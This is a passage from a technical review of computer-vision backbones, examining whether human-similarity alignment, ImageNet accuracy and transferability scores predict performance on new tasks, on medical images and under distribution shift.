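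The medical evidence comes mostly from linear probes on two datasets. On Camelyon, which contains images of lymph-node tissue, fine-tuning changed accuracy by −2.2 to +0.6 points. On Retinopathy, a set of eye photographs, accuracy fell by up to one point for four backbones and rose by 0.3 points for CLIP. (The sixth backbone's original score, 96.1%, looks like a misprint.) In a separate test, OpenFlamingo, a model that takes both images and text, classified several kinds of image better, including medical ones, when the fine-tuned backbones were used to select its labelled examples.

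Sundaram and colleagues describe performance on medical images as largely preserved, which is fair for changes of this size. But they did not train on images from one hospital and test on images from another, or compare scanners, so the results do not show whether a human-aligned model (one fine-tuned to match human similarity judgements) would still perform well at a new hospital or on a new scanner.

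### How AligNet spreads human judgements

Human judgements are expensive to collect, and the THINGS judgements cover only one image of each kind of object. To get more, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained one network to imitate human judgements and used it to generate as many as they needed. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* calls the resulting dataset AligNet.

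The imitator, or teacher, is a large version of SigLIP, a caption-trained network like CLIP. The researchers kept its weights fixed and learned a linear adjustment to its representation, x′ = Wx + b, that brought its odd-one-out choices closer to people's. They trained the adjustment on estimates of how likely people were to make each choice, so the teacher also learned where people disagree. A penalty kept W close to a simple rescaling so that neighbouring images would stay neighbours. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of about 67%.

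The team then used the teacher to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into 500 clusters, and drew 10 million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. For images i, j and k, the teacher's probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / (exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ))

where Sᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two representations. The network to be improved, called the student, produces its own probabilities q in a similar way. Fine-tuning reduces the sum of p log(p/q) over the three pairs, which reaches zero only when student and teacher give the same probabilities. A second penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values.

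Fine-tuning mainly changes how the student model arranges broad categories. Before fine-tuning, one vision transformer placed lizards near plants and fruit that shared their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it placed lizards nearer to other animals.

### What AligNet improved

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four networks on ten datasets with only one labelled example per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on cat and dog breeds rose 2.7-fold in this test. It had fallen after NIGHTS training in a test where the linear probe had plenty of labelled examples.

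They also used BREEDS, a group of four benchmarks in which the subtypes of each class change between training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then be tested on poodles. Every student improved on all four benchmarks. Every student also improved on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points.

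A preprint of the same work, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), gives more detail on changes in image quality and style. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and similar renditions, but the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. For the newer SigLIP 2, the effect on tests of this kind was negligible or harmful. Networks that start out stronger may therefore gain less.

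The preprint also includes the most important control, in which students learned from a teacher without the human adjustment. Most of the improvement with few labelled examples remained, so that improvement came largely from copying a strong teacher. The adjusted teacher still gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. Human judgements seem to add a small but fairly consistent benefit on these tasks.

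On BREEDS, the human contribution may be larger. The teacher network also improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on AligNet, although it had little to learn from copying itself. However, BREEDS consists of ImageNet classes, so the AligNet triplets already contained unlabelled photographs of the breeds that the test treats as new. A network trained from random weights on AligNet alone did almost as well as the pretrained students on BREEDS, but much worse on the tests with few examples. A network therefore seems to do well on BREEDS by learning the arrangement of categories that AligNet teaches. It would not have seen images from a new scanner or an unfamiliar city in training, and the test sets that Muttenthaler and colleagues name include no medical scans or driving data.

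AligNet hardly changed agreement on BAPPS. Scores for the six types of alteration each moved by at most 1.8 points, and DINO became slightly worse at judging distortions. This is unsurprising because AligNet training acts on the final representation, while the BAPPS test used the first five layers. *MAME* likewise reports that models match people on high-level features but not in low-level processing. A network can therefore improve greatly on BREEDS while its Perceptual Score barely changes.

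The two interventions also gave consistent results on THINGS. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned student models directly on the human judgements in THINGS, accuracy with one example per class nearly always fell. AligNet seems to avoid this by applying the same judgements to a far wider range of images. Brain recordings offer another way to make networks more human-like, or at least more primate-like. *Monkey upload* reports that earlier attempts to match networks to activity in the primate visual cortex mostly improved task performance and robustness.

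### Do networks that already agree with people transfer better?

The AligNet preprint contains one small piece of evidence that agreement with human perception improves transfer. Among three label-trained vision transformers, the smallest agreed best with people on THINGS and also did best on BREEDS, while the largest did worst on both. After AligNet training, the order reversed on both. However, this evidence comes from only three closely related networks.

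For unfamiliar conditions, it also matters whether agreement persists as images become harder. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* examined 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, each seen by four people. Because a given strength of blur is not comparable with a given strength of noise, the study put them all on one scale of human difficulty:

difficulty = (average on distorted images − average on clear images) / standard deviation on clear images

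The study converted people's accuracy a to log(a / (1 − a)) before averaging, so lower values mean harder images. Its comparison with models excludes images on which people did no better than guessing.

Many networks made human-like errors on mildly degraded images but not on severely degraded ones. The errors of filter-based networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers under mild degradation, but less human-like under severe degradation. (The paper's introduction states the reverse, but its abstract and results agree with the order given here.) Under severe blur or noise, the filter-based networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Networks trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but people's errors matched one another more closely than any network's errors matched people's.

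Vision transformers were usually more accurate than filter-based networks on clear or nearly clear images, even though their errors were the least human-like when images were mildly degraded. The study measured errors shared by models and people, not transfer, and its human baseline is rough because each condition had four participants.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence on task performance. Participants interpreted features inside six networks, either by pointing to where a feature would respond in a new image or by describing it in words. Networks that agreed more with people on THINGS had features that participants described more plausibly (rank correlation 0.85). Agreement on NIGHTS was not significantly related to how plausible the descriptions were. Networks whose features were described more plausibly tended to be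 worse at segmentation (−0.77), but this correlation was not significant.

These figures limit how agreement and performance can be related. If two quantities have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other cannot exceed

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.85 and b = −0.77, the upper limit is about −0.32, so among these six networks, those that agreed more with people on THINGS must have tended to segment images worse. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule. In an exact test with that sample size, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. Two of the networks were conventional label-trained ones and four were large general-purpose ones, so the pattern may simply reflect a difference between those groups.

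The studies differ on which networks are more human-like. In the AligNet preprint, DINOv2 matches people on 51.2% of THINGS triplets, while ViT-B, a label-trained transformer, matches them on 34.9%, barely above guessing. The correlations that Colin and colleagues report are possible only if their ViT-B ranks above DINOv2. Different versions of ViT-B or different ways of comparing representations may explain the conflict, but a score that depends so much on such choices is a poor guide to transfer.

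### Would a high similarity score justify less testing?

A developer might ask to test its perception module in fewer cities or hospitals after showing an assurance body that the module's backbone agrees unusually well with people. The request has some basis. People cope well with many changes in viewing conditions, and AligNet improved every student on BREEDS and ImageNet-A. A similarity score also measures something that accuracy misses, and a developer can compute it without a diagnosis or a correct label for each image. An assurance body must rely on some indirect evidence, since nobody can test every street or scanner.

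The body should still refuse, mainly because none of these studies links a similarity score to a failure rate. If a module detects all of 300 independently chosen pedestrians, the body can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of such pedestrians. With 150, the limit rises to about 2%. A similarity score could make up the difference only if someone showed that modules with that score rarely miss pedestrians in new cities.

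It is also unclear which score the body should accept. NIGHTS training improved counting but harmed most natural-image classification, while AligNet improved results on BREEDS with almost no effect on BAPPS. A score measured on clear photographs is weak evidence about severe fog or a poor scan, because human-like errors often disappear as images get worse. The developer would probably have measured the backbone before training it for the product, and that training may change its representation again.

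The human judgements are also a problem in medicine because the raters saw everyday objects and scenes. Two scans that look alike to them may call for different diagnoses.

If a high similarity score let developers test less, they would also have a reason to train for the score. In the NIGHTS experiments, training on fewer than 14,000 triplets changed the backbones, and some became worse at judging the distance to a vehicle. A similarity score is more useful for choosing which backbones to try first, since testing the finished module at new sites can still reveal a poor choice.

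## How far ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other tasks

ImageNet accuracy separates weak backbones from strong ones fairly well, but it poorly predicts which strong backbone will do best on a particular task. It is least useful when the new images look nothing like web photographs, or when the task needs information about each part of an image. The evidence here covers transfer to new tasks, not to new conditions.

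### The early evidence

ImageNet accuracy almost perfectly predicted average performance on other classification datasets in the first systematic comparison. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 other datasets, including foods, car models, textures and scenes. They converted each accuracy a to log(a / (1 − a)) before averaging over the 12 datasets, because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The correlation between this average and ImageNet accuracy was 0.99 for frozen networks and 0.96 after fine-tuning.

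These figures overstate how well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on a single task, because averaging over 12 datasets smooths out the variation on each one. The 0.99 also depended on training all the networks in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available weights, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout and label smoothing, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed transfer by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect. A developer who downloads backbones from several organisations and freezes them is also using public weights, so the 0.99 is a poor guide to choosing between them.

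All 12 datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks on each of six datasets that organisations had collected for a practical purpose. The table covers only the networks with ImageNet accuracy above 70%. Its last column gives the expected gain, on a scale of 0 to 100, from choosing a network with 10 points more ImageNet accuracy.

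| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Identifying cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

A small gain can mean that a task is too easy. On the satellite images, every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%, so there was little left to improve. The eye-disease task had room for improvement, but a better ImageNet network did not provide it. Stronger augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03 on a scale that ends at 1. With larger images and extra data as well, the team's best networks reached 0.896, and the winning entry in a public competition reached 0.936.

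Fang and colleagues also found that a network's average score on the other five datasets was a better predictor. It added information beyond the network's ImageNet accuracy for every dataset except the satellite images. This suggests that a developer choosing a backbone for scans should look first at results on other images from outside the web, even if they come from a different field.

### BioBench

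*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) repeats the comparison with newer networks. It covers 46 pretrained networks from 11 families, including CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and several trained specifically on biological images. Its nine ecology tasks contain 3.1 million images from sources such as drones, camera traps, microscopes and museum collections. In some tasks the network must identify the species, and in others an individual beluga whale, an animal's behaviour or the traits of a fish.

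Stevens froze each network and trained a linear probe for each task, usually scoring it by macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the networks' average BioBench scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 58%. The rank correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among networks above 75% on ImageNet. For example, DINOv2 and AIMv2 both reach 86.7% on ImageNet but average 41.7 and 36.9 on BioBench. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on images of living things, also averages 41.7, with only 80.0% on ImageNet.

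The 34% figure depends on which networks are compared. Some were not designed for photographs of everyday objects, including V-JEPA, which was trained on video, and BioTrove, which was trained on biological images. V-JEPA scores slightly higher than BioTrove on ImageNet (49.0% against 45.3%) but much lower on BioBench (22.9 against 31.4). A comparison without specialist networks could well give a different figure.

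Two of the tasks also provide little evidence about which backbone is better, because all the frozen networks did badly on them. On plankton, the best network in each family scored at most 4.2, compared with 2.1 for guessing. On the beluga whales, the highest of these scores was 9.2, while a published system built for the task reached 66.5. Stevens notes that linear probes underestimate what fine-tuning could achieve.

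### Why correlations weaken among the best models

Stevens concludes from the lower correlation above 75% that ImageNet accuracy stops predicting performance there. But almost any correlation weakens when a study keeps only the top of the range. Suppose that BioBench scores rise in a straight line with ImageNet accuracy, and that individual networks scatter around the line by the same amount everywhere. Among the top networks, ImageNet accuracy varies less but the scatter is as large as before, so the scatter accounts for more of the differences in BioBench scores. If r is the correlation among all networks, and u is the spread of ImageNet accuracy among the top networks divided by the spread among all of them, the correlation among the top networks is

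ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.55 and u = 0.7, this gives 0.42. A 30% reduction in spread could therefore account for the whole fall, although the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. The actual reduction was probably larger, because ImageNet accuracy ranges from 33.9% to 88.9% among the best networks of the 11 families, while the six above 75% are within nine points of one another. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.42 is also wide, from 0.15 to 0.65, and includes the overall value of 0.55.

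BioBench does not show that the relationship changes at 75% ImageNet accuracy. This hardly matters to someone choosing a backbone, because nearly all the candidates will be above 75%, where the ranking is unreliable whatever the reason. A correlation can still be strong across a narrow range of accuracies. The 16 networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared also lay within about nine points of one another, but identical training kept the scatter small.

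Stevens estimates that the network with higher ImageNet accuracy does worse on BioBench in about 22% of pairs across all networks, and in about 30% of pairs among networks above 75% ImageNet accuracy. These estimates need correcting because they use the formula ½(1 − ρ), where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The formula is correct for Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

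Spearman's coefficient instead uses the differences d between each network's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four networks rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ImageNet and 2, 1, 4, 3 on BioBench. Each rank differs by one, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6, and the paper's rule, ½(1 − ρ), gives a 20% chance of error. But the two rankings disagree on two of the six pairs, or 33%. Replacing ρ with Kendall's τ, which is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33, gives the correct 33%.

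Calculating the exact error rates for BioBench would require the individual scores. If ImageNet and BioBench scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, Spearman correlations of 0.55 and 0.42 mean that ImageNet accuracy would rank about 31% and 36% of model pairs in the wrong order. Random guessing would get half of them wrong, so ImageNet accuracy still helps, but less than the paper states.

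### Other qualities that rise with accuracy

Accuracy does go together with several other desirable qualities. Across their 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found that the more accurate ones also tended to have

- higher robustness to new styles, meaning that they kept more of their accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and similar images;
- better object focus, meaning that they lost less accuracy when the background came from a different class;
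- more shape bias, meaning that they more often went by shape when an image combined, say, the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant;
- better class balance, meaning that their accuracy and confidence varied less from class to class.

More accurate networks also resisted adversarial attacks better. These attacks make tiny changes to an image, calculated to cause a mistake.

ImageNet accuracy was strongly linked to class balance, partly because the maximum possible imbalance shrinks as accuracy rises. If average accuracy is A, the standard deviation of the class accuracies cannot exceed √(A(1 − A)), which is 0.43 at 76% accuracy and 0.30 at 90%.

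It is unclear whether more accurate networks are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Hesse and colleagues report in one place that more accurate networks have significantly lower calibration error, but elsewhere they leave accuracy out of the list of qualities significantly linked to calibration error. The error rose with accuracy among filter-based networks and fell among transformers, though neither trend was significant. A hospital that relies on a model's confidence should therefore measure calibration directly.

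A change in training can break the correlation even where it is clear overall. The study compared 19 conventionally trained networks with versions trained for 600 epochs under the A1 recipe. Average accuracy rose from 79% to 80%, but the share of accuracy the networks kept on images in new styles fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Networks trained on images and text were less accurate than their conventional counterparts, at 74% against 81%, but kept all their accuracy on the new styles, while the conventional networks kept 0.56 of theirs. The relationship with shape bias is strong for filter-based networks but weak for transformers.

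Hesse and colleagues combine the nine qualities into one score by measuring how many standard deviations a network lies above or below the average on each. The ranking depends on which tests are used. When they substituted a harsher test of adversarial robustness, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks took the top five places, although their ImageNet accuracies were only 73% to 77%.

### When patch representations get worse

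Outlining a pedestrian or estimating the distance to a car requires good representations of individual image patches, but the usual ImageNet probe uses only a summary of the whole image. That summary can improve while the patch representations get worse. Siméoni and colleagues observed this when they trained their 7-billion-weight DINOv3 network for a million steps. Its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its segmentation score on Pascal VOC began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. The segmentation score of a 1.1-billion-weight network fell less.

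DINOv3 is trained with one objective for its summary of the whole image and another for its patches, in which the network predicts the representations of hidden patches. Siméoni and colleagues found that the summary objective comes to dominate in long training runs. The patch representations then grow more similar to the summary and lose information about their own location. At 200,000 steps, a patch mainly resembled other patches that belonged with it, but by 600,000 steps it also resembled many unrelated ones. If road and pedestrian patches both mostly encode "city street", a linear layer will struggle to separate them, even though the summary may still be excellent for naming the scene.

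The team's remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier version of itself that had better patch representations. Let X be a table with one row per patch, each row scaled to length 1. The product XXᵀ then contains the similarity of every pair of patches in the image. The extra training loss is

‖XXᵀ − X₀X₀ᵀ‖²

where X₀ comes from the earlier version. The loss is zero when the two versions agree on which patches are alike, even if the representations themselves have changed.

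After this repair, the overlap score on ADE20k, a set of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, rose from 50.3 to 55.7, and the depth error on the indoor photographs of NYUv2 fell from 0.307 to 0.281. ImageNet accuracy slipped from 88.2% to 88.0%. Someone choosing between the two versions by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at both segmentation and depth. (The evidence for a decline during training comes from segmentation. For depth, the paper shows the gain from the repair.)

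Fully trained networks show a similar mismatch between ImageNet accuracy and performance on other tasks. In Stevens's tests, a SigLIP 2 network with about a billion weights scored 88.9% on ImageNet, compared with 86.7% for DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues compared large versions of the same two backbones by using a linear layer on frozen patch representations. SigLIP 2 did worse on Cityscapes street scenes, with an overlap score of 64.8 against DINOv2's 75.6, and its depth error on KITTI was about 25% higher. SigLIP 2 learned to match whole images to captions, which may explain why its patch representations contain less precise information.

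Siméoni and colleagues did not see the problem when they trained smaller networks to imitate the large one, but developers of medical backbones are taking precautions. *HERO* (2026) describes a network for cancer tissue images that was trained for a further 20,000 steps with Gram anchoring, with its own state at 200,000 steps as the reference. The remedy's effects also vary between networks. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that takes its reference from a DINO network. In a medium-sized network, the variant made it much easier to match the same point across two views, but had mixed effects on how much information the patches carried about local appearance. In a larger network, information about appearance improved in the deep layers, but matching did not consistently improve.

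### Ranking networks before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every candidate is the most reliable way to find the best backbone for a task, but it takes a lot of computation. Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024), in *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*, trained over 20,000 models to establish the true rankings for 11 medical tasks. Transferability scores are meant to predict such rankings with less computation, usually from a single pass of the new images through each pretrained network.

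One of the oldest is LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction. Suppose an ImageNet network looks at n skin photographs with known diagnoses. It has no class for melanoma, so it spreads its probability over classes such as "starfish" and "pizza". These answers are wrong, but could still be informative if the network consistently answers "starfish" for one diagnosis and "pizza" for the other. Write θ(z|xᵢ) for the probability that the network gives to class z on photograph i. LEEP first estimates how often each diagnosis y accompanies each class z:

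P(y|z) = (sum of θ(z|xᵢ) over photographs with diagnosis y) / (sum of θ(z|xᵢ) over all photographs)

It then uses these values to predict the diagnoses, and averages the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log( Σ_z P(yᵢ|z) θ(z|xᵢ) )

If the network's outputs separate two diagnoses perfectly, LEEP is log 1 = 0, its highest value. If the outputs are unrelated to the diagnosis and both diagnoses are equally common, LEEP is log 0.5, or about −0.69. Another popular score, LogME, does not use the original classes. It estimates how well a linear model on the network's representation could account for the new labels.

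Juodelyte and colleagues tested six existing scores and their own new one. They fine-tuned all the weights on only 100 training images per class, and compared predicted with true rankings using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top places. In their first test, the networks had the same design but different pretraining datasets. LEEP's correlations were positive but modest for all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.18 to 0.56. The new score had the best average rank, but its lead over LEEP, LogME and two others was not statistically significant.

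The second test compared nine network designs, all pretrained on ImageNet, which is closer to the choice most developers face. None of the seven scores correlated positively with true performance on every task, and five of them, including LEEP and the new score, correlated negatively on most tasks. The researchers then reversed these five, so that a low score counted as good, and LEEP correlated positively on 10 of the 11 tasks. But a developer could not have known to reverse it without first fine-tuning the networks, which the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

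These scores may fail because they depend heavily on the representation before fine-tuning, which full fine-tuning can change a great deal. Some of the failures matter little in practice. On images of blood cells, the best and worst networks differed by only 0.004 in area under the ROC curve, so even a perfect ranking would have barely improved performance.

Simple rules of thumb, such as choosing the larger dataset or the one most similar to the target task, did no better. Pretraining on 546 breast ultrasound images gave better results than pretraining on 13,932 abdominal CT images on seven of nine tasks. For detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, pretraining on other chest X-rays gave an area under the curve of 0.933, compared with 0.984 for ImageNet. On retinal scans, however, pretraining on a collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images gave 0.969, compared with 0.926 for ImageNet.

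### Pretraining that does not suit the task

A network's pretraining task may matter as much as the images it was trained on. In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two networks trained on thousands of prostate MRI scans. ProFound learned to fill in hidden parts of a scan. ProViCNet started from DINOv2 and learned to tell patches apart, using biopsy-confirmed lesions. The team adapted both to five tasks: grading how suspicious a scan looks, outlining lesions, sharpening images, correcting distortions, and converting one type of MRI image into another.

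To measure how well a task suited the pretraining, Huang and colleagues compared each network's representations of the same scans before and after fine-tuning. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, first defines the similarity of two representations as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²). The squared discrepancy is then

(average k within the "before" set) + (average k within the "after" set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

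which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart.

ProFound's representations hardly changed when it learned to correct distortions (0.006), a task much like its pretraining, but changed a lot for grading (0.80) and outlining lesions (0.54). ProViCNet showed the reverse, with 0.005 for outlining lesions and 0.78 for correcting distortions. The more the representations changed, the less the network improved on a specialised model for the same task (correlation stronger than −0.8). ProFound's pretraining barely helped with grading, scoring 0.634 compared with 0.620 for the same design trained from scratch, on a test set of only 148 scans.

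The idea is plausible and fits DINOv3's results with patches, but the evidence is weak. It comes from two networks and five tasks, and the paper has inconsistencies. It reports gains for ProFound of 21.23% in grading and 8.99% in outlining lesions, and the same two figures swapped for ProViCNet, which is very unlikely to be right. It also describes the main part of ProFound as frozen during fine-tuning, in which case its representations should not have changed. Even if the correlation holds, the measure could not replace a trial on the new task, because a developer can calculate it only after fine-tuning the network, when they can test its performance directly.

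## When accuracy carries over to new conditions and when it does not

When a model is used in a new place for the same task, its in-distribution accuracy often predicts how it will rank there against other models. Predicting its actual accuracy there is harder and usually requires testing similar models in that place. Models that are more accurate overall can also do worse on large groups of images.

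### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, as different as vision transformers and simple methods that look up the most similar stored example. It plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis.

Before plotting, the team transformed both accuracies with the inverse normal function, Φ⁻¹. For an accuracy p, this function gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 95% becomes 1.64 and 99% becomes 2.33. Like the conversion that Kornblith and colleagues used, it stretches the scale near 100%. After this transformation, the points often lie close to a straight line.

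As an invented example, suppose the line for a new city is y = 0.9x − 0.6. A model with 90% accuracy in its home city has x = 1.28, so y = 0.55, which converts back to 71% accuracy in the new city. A model with 95% accuracy in its home city should reach 81% in the new one.

The table shows some of the fits Miller and colleagues found. R² is the share of the variation in transformed out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

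| Training images | New test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A new set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated household objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
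| Camera-trap photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more training images moved it along the line relating accuracy under the original conditions to accuracy under new ones, but not off it. Miller and colleagues also cite studies that found similar trends in object detection and magnetic resonance imaging.

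R² measures how closely the models follow the line, so it can be high even when accuracy drops sharply. In the invented city, the model that was better at home is still better, but its error rate has risen from 5% to 19%. An assurance body that relied on the stable ranking would approve a model that makes nearly four times as many mistakes as its developer reported.

Even a good fit leaves some uncertainty about a single model's accuracy. If the transformed accuracies under the new conditions have a standard deviation of 0.5, an R² of 0.984 means that models typically lie about 0.5 × √(1 − 0.984) = 0.06 from the line. For a model with a predicted accuracy of 81%, that distance is about 2 percentage points, compared with about 5 points if R² is 0.881.

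The larger practical difficulty is that the line's slope and height vary from one change of conditions to another. Drawing the line for a new city therefore requires either testing several models on labelled images from that city or using a method that estimates accuracy without labels.

### Effective robustness

Some models do better in new conditions than their in-distribution accuracy would suggest. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy in new conditions and the accuracy predicted by the line that ordinarily trained models follow. In the invented city, the line predicts 71% accuracy for a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, so a model that reaches 78% has an effective robustness of 7 percentage points.

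A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily the best choice. A model with 80% accuracy at home and 65% in the city is 9 points above the line, but the ordinary model with 95% at home is still much more accurate in the city. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method does anything beyond raising accuracy in general.

Pretraining on other images sometimes improves accuracy in new conditions by more than the gain in the original conditions would predict. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet. On satellite images and CIFAR-10, these models were more accurate than models trained from scratch in both the original and new conditions, but the same line related the two accuracies for both groups. On camera-trap photographs, the pretrained models followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints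 may help with unfamiliar camera positions, whereas satellites always look from above. This is conjecture, but it fits the general idea that pretraining helps most when it covers the kind of variation found in the new place.

Models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also departed from the linear trend between accuracy on the original photographs and accuracy on the new ones. ImageNet classifiers whose answers were restricted to the CIFAR-10 classes lost less accuracy on the new photographs than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original collection, and part from the new photographs being harder.

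### Why the points form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the pattern. There are two equally common classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre, at μ and −μ, with random spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(m), where

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

is the distance from a class's centre to the classifier's boundary, measured in units of the spread.

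In the new conditions, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the centres also move by an amount β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖)

Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ. That term is small when images have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any fixed θ. The team's simulation used 100,000 dimensions, α = 0.7 and γ = 1. With these values, a classifier with 95% accuracy in the original conditions should reach about 87.5% in the new ones.

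The argument holds only if the direction of the change is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the new conditions remove or reverse a feature that some classifiers use heavily, the last term can be large and will differ between classifiers. Marks that a hospital's scanner leaves on its images could be such a feature. The proof also covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour and random-forest models followed the same line in the simulation.

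The theory requires the random variation to keep the same pattern across pixels and change only in strength, and it correctly predicted an exception when the pattern changed. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

A more important exception for medicine is Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals. The researchers tested models on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong augmentation reduced it, but ImageNet pretraining did not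 restore the linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital.

The similarity of test patches from the same slide or hospital may be part of the reason. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by making many altered copies of a small set of photographs. Copies in the test set made out-of-distribution accuracy much more variable, while copies in the training set had a smaller effect. A thousand patches from a few slides can therefore be much weaker evidence than a thousand from different patients.

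### When the more accurate model does worse

When results are scattered, as on Camelyon17, in-distribution accuracy does not help predict accuracy under new conditions. It would be misleading if the two were inversely correlated, which can happen when models rely on a shortcut. For example, if two classes swap their usual backgrounds under the new conditions, the more a model relies on the background, the higher its in-distribution accuracy and the lower its accuracy after the swap.

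A large earlier study found no such trade-off on real datasets. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the choice of models hid it. They took ten backbones trained on Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed. They froze each backbone and retrained its final scoring layer from ten random starts, for one to ten epochs each, which gave 1,000 classifiers.

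Among classifiers with the same backbone, more training tended to raise in-distribution accuracy slightly and lower accuracy at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten backbones together and included only the classifiers trained for ten epochs. As in the earlier study, the points formed a vertical band, because in-distribution accuracy was similar across classifiers while accuracy at the new hospital varied widely.

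To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. For each training image, the penalty compares how each pair of classifiers would respond to small changes in the representation, and is highest when they respond in the same way. The resulting classifiers showed a clearer pattern, in which accuracy at the new hospital rose to a peak and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased.

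The penalty deliberately produces unusual classifiers, so these results show what is possible rather than what a developer would normally get. The ordinary classifiers differed so little in in-distribution accuracy that some of the downward trends are visible only in enlarged plots. But the team also found inverse correlations, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets without the penalty. One was waterbirds, a set of composite images in which the background usually predicts the type of bird.

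Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. The trade-off is also not inevitable. The best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of the team's classifiers on data from both the training hospitals and the new hospital, because their developers had built in extra knowledge of the task.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that an inverse correlation can arise without shortcuts, when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. This may be because a model can fit wrong labels only by memorising irrelevant details, which then cause errors under new conditions. Medical labels often contain errors, so this could matter in hospitals even if their images contain no obvious shortcut.

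### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut in place

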